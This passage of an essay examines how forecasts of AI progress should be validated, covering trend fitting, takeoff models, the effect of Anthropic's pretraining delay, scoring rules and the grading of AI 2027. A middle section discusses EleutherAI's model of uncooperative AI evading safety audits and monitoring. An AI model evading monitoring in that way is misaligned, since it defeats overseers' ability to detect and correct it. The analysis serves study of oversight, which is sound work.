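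Some evidence suggests that the change has begun. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer. METR's investigation attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI's help with research. This is stronger evidence than Amodei's impression, but both concern a company that outsiders can't examine freely. The time horizon gives less support, because its doubling time hardly changed during 2026. The evidence makes it likely that automation has started to change the pace of progress at Anthropic, but not that the whole industry has left its earlier trend.

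In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend watching automation directly. They call AI's effect on AI research the most relevant early indicator of sudden gains, and suggest that planners reconsider their longer timelines once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Benchmark scores would be a poor substitute, because the early speedup would be hard to see in a noisy trend. In Kwa's equations, when AI does half the tasks, software research speeds up by a factor of only 2^0.2 to 2^0.35, or 1.15 to 1.27, over the middle and upper part of Kwa's range.

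### Six weeks that cost two or three days

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts that depend on decisions, because an official can't learn from a 20% chance of some event whether any action would change it. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage that gives a model its basic abilities. The next day, Lifland (2026) reported one such forecast in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

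The figure is small mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and its existing AI models can go on writing code, running experiments and improving algorithms, and the next run can use whatever they find. Only the extra help that the new model would have given during those weeks is lost. If the new model would have made research 5% to 7% faster, the loss is 5% to 7% of 42 days, or two to three days. With a 20% speedup, the loss would be more than eight days.

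The calculation also holds only if the first dangerous model is a later one, whose date depends on the state of research and not on when this particular run began. If every later run had to wait for the one before it, and nothing useful could happen in between, that model would be delayed by the full six weeks. The result therefore depends on how much of AI progress comes from research that can continue during a pause and how much from finishing large runs in sequence.

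Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the delay. UA.News reports that Amodei also expects continuing small-scale research to make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it. An estimated delay of two or three days implies that this research makes up for about 95%. Amodei's view and the estimate may be compatible, since Anthropic's next model could be weeks late with almost no delay to the arrival of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 further employees to safety and related work, which could slow its capability research in a way that a delayed run alone would not.

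*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His claim is about Anthropic's position among its rivals. The company could lose much of a lead in six weeks with little effect on when somebody builds a dangerous system. The delay could also reduce the risk without changing that date, if Anthropic uses the time to improve its security and alignment.

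Amodei proposed a different measure for the law, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic will try 14 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran this through the AI Futures Project's takeoff model as well. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) The estimates are:

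| Measure | Milestone | Median or central delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-to-90-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

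A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model, so research always depends on slightly older AI. The same number of days also causes more delay when progress is fast, because the AI that researchers have to use is then further behind the newest. But 126 days is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing could provide. Gould and Bostock explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

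The two sets of estimates roughly agree, but they come from the same family of models, so an error in how they model the feedback would affect both. An earlier version failed to predict the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. A company that could avoid the wait by releasing many small updates would face a shorter delay.

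A fitted trend does not provide a comparable estimate. Someone looking only at METR's line could not tell whether to move it six weeks to the right or leave it where it is.

### Numbers for things nobody has measured

A mechanistic model can also produce definite results about causes that no one knows how to measure. In 2026 a research team modeled how regulation might restrain AI, using system dynamics, which represents a system as stocks (quantities that build up or drain away) and the flows between them. In the team's model, more capable AI causes more harm, harm creates public grievance, and grievance leads to regulation that limits capabilities, while companies that profit from AI lobby against that regulation. The team put every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 for capabilities means full artificial general intelligence.

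A smaller version shows when a limit can stop growth that feeds on itself. With C for capability and M for the strength of the limit, its behaviour follows from

dC/dt = a(C − M)

dM/dt = c(C − M).

Capability grows at a rate of a times the gap between it and the limit. The same gap creates pressure to strengthen the limit, which rises at a rate of c times the gap. The gap therefore grows at a rate of a − c, so it widens if a is larger and shrinks if c is larger. Suppose capability starts at 1, the limit starts at 0, and a is 0.5 per year. If c is 0.75, capability levels off at 3. If c is 0.5, capability grows in a straight line, and if c is 0.4, it grows exponentially and reaches 9.6 after ten years.

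The conclusion that governments must respond faster than AI feeds its own growth is plausible and doesn't depend on the starting values. But c stands for a long chain of events, from an accident through news coverage, public anger and lobbying to an enforced law. Nobody has measured c, and there is little reason to expect it to stay constant. It could double after an alarming incident or halve after a successful lobbying campaign, so the Lucas critique applies to it as much as to any fitted coefficient.

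The team discusses the danger of reification, or treating part of a model as a real thing. A value of 0.6 for public grievance looks like a measurement, though no instrument or survey produced it. The team defends its model by saying that having to write a number down exposed assumptions they had never examined and left them less certain. That is a good reason to build such a model, but someone who sees only the finished graph doesn't get this benefit.

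They use the output mainly to check whether their ideas fit together, and when the model produced something implausible, they reconsidered its logic. The output of a model built this way will tend to match its makers' expectations, so the match isn't evidence that a pause would work as the graph shows. They had not yet tested how sensitive the results are to the parameters.

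## How should each kind of model be validated?

Validating a model means comparing it with observations that could have shown it to be wrong. Trends in AI keep producing such observations, so testing a fitted model mainly takes discipline. A mechanistic model of something that hasn't happened yet is harder to test, because most of the available data are relevant to only part of it.

### Testing a fitted trend

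The analyst should choose the form of the curve, the start date, the AI models to include and the measure of error before seeing the test data. Otherwise, the analyst could try many curves and report only one that passed by luck. If ten wrong forms each have a 10% chance of passing, independently of one another, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes.

The test data should be the latest observations, not a random sample, because a random sample mostly tests whether a curve can fill gaps between observations, which almost any smooth curve can do. In the SIR epidemic, the city had 3,970 infected people on day 30, 26,600 on day 40 and 112,000 on day 50. An exponential through days 30 and 50 gives 21,100 for day 40, which is 21% too low. An exponential through days 30 and 40 gives 178,000 for day 50, which is 59% too high. With daily counts, an exponential through days 39 and 41 would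 miss day 40 by only 0.2%.

A new model should have to beat the existing trend line, since beating a forecast of no change is easy when something has grown for years. METR's longest time horizon grew from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, or 4.8 doublings. A forecast of no change would have missed by all 4.8 doublings, the seven-month doubling trend by 1.9, and the four-month trend by about a quarter of one. A new model should also be compared with curves of other shapes on new data, since the sigmoid that fitted METR's early horizons well soon failed.

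A forecast should be a whole distribution, and the score should depend on how much probability it gave to what happened. Suppose four forecasters in March 2025 all used the seven-month trend, which gives about 7 hours for November 2026, but differed in their confidence. If each forecast is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a standard penalty is

log s + m²/(2s²),

where s is the standard deviation and m is the miss, both in doublings. Apart from a constant, this is minus the logarithm of the probability density at the outcome, so lower is better.

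| Standard deviation | 95% range | Penalty if the outcome is 7 hours | Penalty if the outcome is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 doublings | 3.7 to 14 hours | −0.7 | 6.5 |
| 1 doubling | 1.9 to 28 hours | 0 | 1.8 |
| 2 doublings | 29 minutes to 110 hours | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 4 doublings | 2 minutes to 1,700 hours | 1.4 | 1.5 |

If the trend had held, the most confident forecaster would have beaten the one with a standard deviation of 2 by 1.4 points. Instead, the confident forecaster lost by 5.4 points because it gave the actual result less than 1/200 of the probability density that the other did. Wider forecasts didn't always score better, though, as the widest did worse than the second widest.

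One outcome can't show who forecasts well, and many outcomes help only if the forecast errors are fairly independent. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. But all the forecasts covered the same acceleration, so the comparison is closer to one test than to hundreds, and anyone who always expects fast progress would have scored well.

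Forecasts of different quantities are more informative. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of predictions about several measures. According to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the respondents expected a top score of 88% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. But they underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. A forecaster who was optimistic or pessimistic about everything wouldn't make both mistakes.

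### Testing a mechanism before the event

Nobody can score a forecast of fully automated AI research until the date has passed, but researchers can test parts of the model sooner. In Kwa's eight-parameter model, the parameter v sets how fast automation spreads as effective compute grows. Two measurements of uplift, u₁ and u₂, are enough to estimate it:

v = log[(u₂ − 1)/(u₁ − 1)] / log(growth in effective compute)

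Suppose effective compute grows 13-fold between the two. If uplift rises from 1.5 to 2.2, 1/v is 2.9, near the middle of Kwa's range of 1.5 to 4.2. If uplift rises to 4 instead, 1/v is 1.4, just outside the range. Kwa's note for METR suggests other sources, such as giving older AI models the tasks that people now give to newer ones, or listing what companies automate each year.

Such a test is only as reliable as its data. Sarma and colleagues recount a METR trial in which experienced programmers believed that early-2025 AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. METR's later study found a small speed-up. A modeller who relied on the programmers' own estimates in the first trial would have mistaken a slowdown for a speed-up.

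A modeller can also combine sound parts incorrectly, so the whole model needs to be checked against past patterns that weren't used to tune it. titotal did this kind of check by running the forecast behind *AI 2027* backwards, which exposed a bug.

A full backtest would be better still. Kwa wanted to run one on pre-2026 data but concluded that it was likely not feasible, because AI did very little AI research before 2025 and automation is the main effect in the model. The model's equations imply that such a test could reveal little. If AI could do 40% of research tasks in January 2026 and effective compute had grown 13-fold over the previous year, then AI could do 11% of the tasks in January 2025 with 1/v at 1.5, or 27% with 1/v at 4.2. With α at 0.2, automation multiplies the speed of software research by 1.02 in the first case and 1.06 in the second.

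All estimates of past software progress are too imprecise to detect that 4% difference, yet the two values of 1/v give dates for 99% automation that are more than five years apart. A model could therefore pass the backtest by getting compute and staff right while being badly wrong about automation. This problem shrinks as AI does more of the work. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration already allows a rough test, which the AI Futures Model failed.

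Sensitivity tests show which assumptions a result depends on. Most modellers vary the parameters, but the form of the equations can matter as much. EleutherAI's model keeps the rates of leakage and self-reproduction constant. When EleutherAI let them fluctuate, the share of simulations in which uncooperative AI stayed below 10% fell from 35% to between 20% and 29%, depending on the size and type of the fluctuations. In 2026, the AI Futures Project found that the structure of its earlier model left out the time needed to train a new AI model before a software improvement takes effect. Including that time made very fast takeoffs less likely.

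Neither kind of sensitivity test shows that a model is right. A result can hold under every variation the modeller thought of and still be wrong because they all leave out the same cause. The modeller has to predict something in advance to get evidence from outside the model.

### A prediction that many theories share

EleutherAI lists five predictions and finds support for one, that newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same AI model. The prediction follows from the formula m/(m + e) for the share of misbehaviour that developers notice, where m rises as auditing methods improve and e rises as the AI model gets better at evasion. An AI model that nobody changes can't get better at evasion, so e stays fixed while m rises.

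EleutherAI checked this against Anthropic's model cards, the reports that accompany its new models. Several cards report scores for misaligned behaviour in the same older models, on a scale from 1 to 10, from an automated audit called Petri. The same model's score tends to rise from one card to the next. EleutherAI read the scores off bar charts, with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 points, and calls the result a postdiction because the data already existed.

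Other explanations predict the same rise. Both the Petri version and the AI model that judges the transcripts changed between cards. A stricter judge would give the same behaviour a higher score. New scenarios could also provoke misbehaviour that the old ones didn't, even if the old audit had missed nothing. Audit designers also have little reason to replace a test with one that finds less misbehaviour.

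Suppose the rise had a 95% chance of occurring if EleutherAI's model is right and an 85% chance if it is wrong. Observing the rise would multiply the odds in favour of the model by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, raising someone's confidence in it from 50% to 53%. The prediction also doesn't depend on the model's most worrying assumptions, that uncooperative AI reproduces itself and works to evade monitoring.

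The evidence also isn't fully separate from the calibration, because EleutherAI used the same cards to estimate how fast developers fix known problems. The argument isn't circular, since that estimate compared successive AI models under one audit, while the test compared one AI model under successive audits. But a fault in the Petri scores could affect both the estimate and the test.

Anthropic could distinguish between some of the explanations by having the new judge score the old transcripts. If the scores rose, the new judge would be stricter or more perceptive, and people could read a sample to find out which. If they didn't, the cause would be the new scenarios.

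A second, more demanding prediction is that the misbehaviour rate newer audits find in an old AI model should eventually level off, provided they use tasks typical of its time. If the true rate is 5%, monitoring and evasion start out equal, and each new audit doubles monitoring, the observed rate rises from 2.5% to 3.3%, 4.0% and 4.4%. If the rate were rising only because the judge kept getting stricter, it wouldn't necessarily level off. It would also level off if auditors ran out of ideas, as EleutherAI acknowledges, so the same methods would have to keep finding new problems elsewhere.

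A further prediction is that monitoring will work worst when the newest AI models do tasks they have only just become capable of. Another is that a sudden rise in uncooperative behaviour will make the observed rate rise and then fall, because AI systems need time to develop new ways of evading detection.

The last prediction tests the idea of self-reproduction most directly. If efforts to detect and suppress misbehaviour stay the same, the observed rate of misbehaviour should begin to bend upwards, probably along with evidence that it passes from one AI system to another. But companies keep changing those efforts, so someone could explain away a flat trend by saying that safety work had improved. EleutherAI also gives no date or size for the bend.

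Even years of good monitoring data might not show which path the industry is on. For every simulation that ended well, EleutherAI found another that ended badly, even though observed misbehaviour in the two never differed by more than two percentage points. Early readings help somewhat. Of the simulations in which observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's level at the point when AI labour matches human labour, 60% end well, compared with 29% of the others.

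### Grading *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said their goal in *AI 2027* was predictive accuracy, and they included many numbers in the scenario, so it is much easier to grade than most writing about the future. They later added that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

The AI Futures Project graded the scenario twice in 2026 by its pace. At a pace of 50%, reality moves half as fast as the scenario. These are some of the results from February:

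| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading US company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The overall grade depended on the scoring method. Averaging by category gave a pace of 58% to 66%. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally gave a higher mean, 75%, because seven of them concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. The project preferred the lower figures because it didn't want compute to dominate. The time horizon alone scored 104% when compared with a central path from the project's own forecasting model, or 66% when compared with the path on its published graph, which contained an error.

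In August, the AI Futures Project put the actual pace at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's. The scenario was furthest off on public attention to AI, which hadn't risen in the survey the project had chosen to measure it. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects and make compute a high priority by mid-2026, but the project saw no sign of this. The project also didn't think leading AI companies had reached the scenario's level of security. The scenario was close on China's lag, which it put at about six months, compared with an estimate of seven.

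The August grade left out the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and compute in late 2025, as well as one about the compute budget of China's leading AI company, for lack of data. Old predictions are weak evidence about the current pace, but dropping the SWE-bench miss raised the average, while dropping compute predictions that had come true may have lowered it. Because the set of predictions changed, the rise from about 65% to between 70% and 90% doesn't measure how much closer actual progress had come to the predicted pace.

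The grade isn't independent, because the people who wrote the scenario also chose which predictions to count and how to average them. They had to estimate AI's effect on research speed, since nobody can observe it directly. Reality is behind the scenario on that item largely because they now think the effect was smaller in early 2025 than they did when they wrote it. The grade is more credible because they published their spreadsheet and reported their misses, so others can recalculate it.

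By November the assessment of research speed had reversed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right. Naam's analysis of OpenAI's internal data suggests the opposite, and an average pace hides disagreements this large.

The grade is useful for adjusting the scenario's dates. A milestone that the scenario reaches after 21 months would take 28 months at 75% of the scenario's pace and 35 months at 60%. The grade provides much less evidence about the scenario's most distinctive claim, that automated research produces superintelligence within about a year, because that part of the scenario takes place in 2027. Someone who expected the earlier trends to continue and then flatten could have earned a similar grade so far.

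An outside grader can reduce the conflict of interest. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) judges the main predictions in a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected artificial general intelligence by 2027. It counts three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

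### Several models instead of one

Two modellers can agree on every parameter they share and still get different answers because their equations differ. This is called structural uncertainty. Suppose one model gives a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Another uses the same steps but allows for a reliable safety method that is equally likely to arrive before or after the dangerous moment, so it gives 5%. Refining the first model's parameters would not reveal this uncertainty.

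The usual remedy is to run several differently built models and combine their distributions. The combined variance is

average variance within the models + variance between their central forecasts.

Suppose one model predicts a milestone in 2028 and another predicts it in 2034, each with a standard deviation of one year. With equal weights, the combined forecast has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10 and a standard deviation of 3.2 years. The average date, 2031, would be a poor summary because both models assign it a low probability.

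Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability it gave to what has happened. If the forecasts with penalties of 6.5 and 1.1 in the earlier table started with equal weights, one outcome would cut the first one's weight to 0.5%. This is sensible when there are many well-measured outcomes. With only a few, a change in METR's tasks could eliminate a good model, so roughly equal weights are safer until there are more outcomes.

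For automated AI research, the record is too short to determine the weights, so the AI Futures Project's forecasters choose them by judgement. They also adjust the combined result for errors they can't identify. In August, Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Three months later, evidence from Anthropic suggested the probability should be higher. An unknown error could make a forecast too early or too late, which is a reason to widen the range in both directions instead of only moving it later.

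Combining models doesn't correct a mistake they all share. If they all use the same over-optimistic schedule for growth in compute, their forecast dates are all too early, even if they agree closely. A better check is to change the shared assumption in every model at once. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated even when their models use different equations.

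Two models can also agree because one borrows assumptions from the other. EleutherAI tried to reproduce the ending of *AI 2027* in which developers slow down and regain control of their AI. It set leakage at 0.9 to match the story and found that detecting and fixing misbehaviour would have to become 30 times as productive. The story's tenfold slowdown and an estimated tenfold increase in safety work would produce about a 30-fold increase if safety research has strongly diminishing returns. EleutherAI calls the match surprising, but says that a leakage of 0.8 or 0.99 would have given a very different result and that nothing in the story clearly supports one of these values over the others.

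### What a published model should report

Anyone who publishes a forecast should keep a dated copy of the model, its code and its data, and continue to score that copy after revising the model. Kokotajlo may have had good reason to lower the required time horizon in April, but if only the latest version is scored, such revisions can keep a forecast's errors from being counted.

A forecast should give a full probability distribution for a quantity that others can look up, and name the date and source for the answer. It should also state its conditions. The AI Futures Project clarified in August that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its supplementary materials had implied that it allowed for other delays, though some of its forecasters were not allowing for any. Now that Anthropic has postponed a training run, a grader needs to know whether a late milestone would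 count as a miss.

For a fitted model, outsiders need to know which curves and data ranges the analyst tried and rejected, which observations were held out, and how accurately the simplest trend line predicted them. A mechanistic model needs a table showing whether each number was measured, estimated, calibrated or assumed. It also needs the results of changing the equations as well as the parameters, and at least one prediction that a plausible rival model would get wrong. EleutherAI and Kwa partly meet these standards. EleutherAI fixed the random seed of its simulations so others can reproduce the figures exactly, and Kwa published the notebook with the calculations.

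Sarma and colleagues say that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential forecasting models or checked their code for errors. They want institutions outside the AI companies to do this routinely. One determined reader can find a lot when the code is public, as titotal's critique shows.

Publication is harder when the key data belong to a company. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones, but critics question whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. If a company must redact data for commercial reasons, the report can still list which conclusions depend on the redacted data. A second group, with access that the company can't withdraw, could also repeat the analysis.
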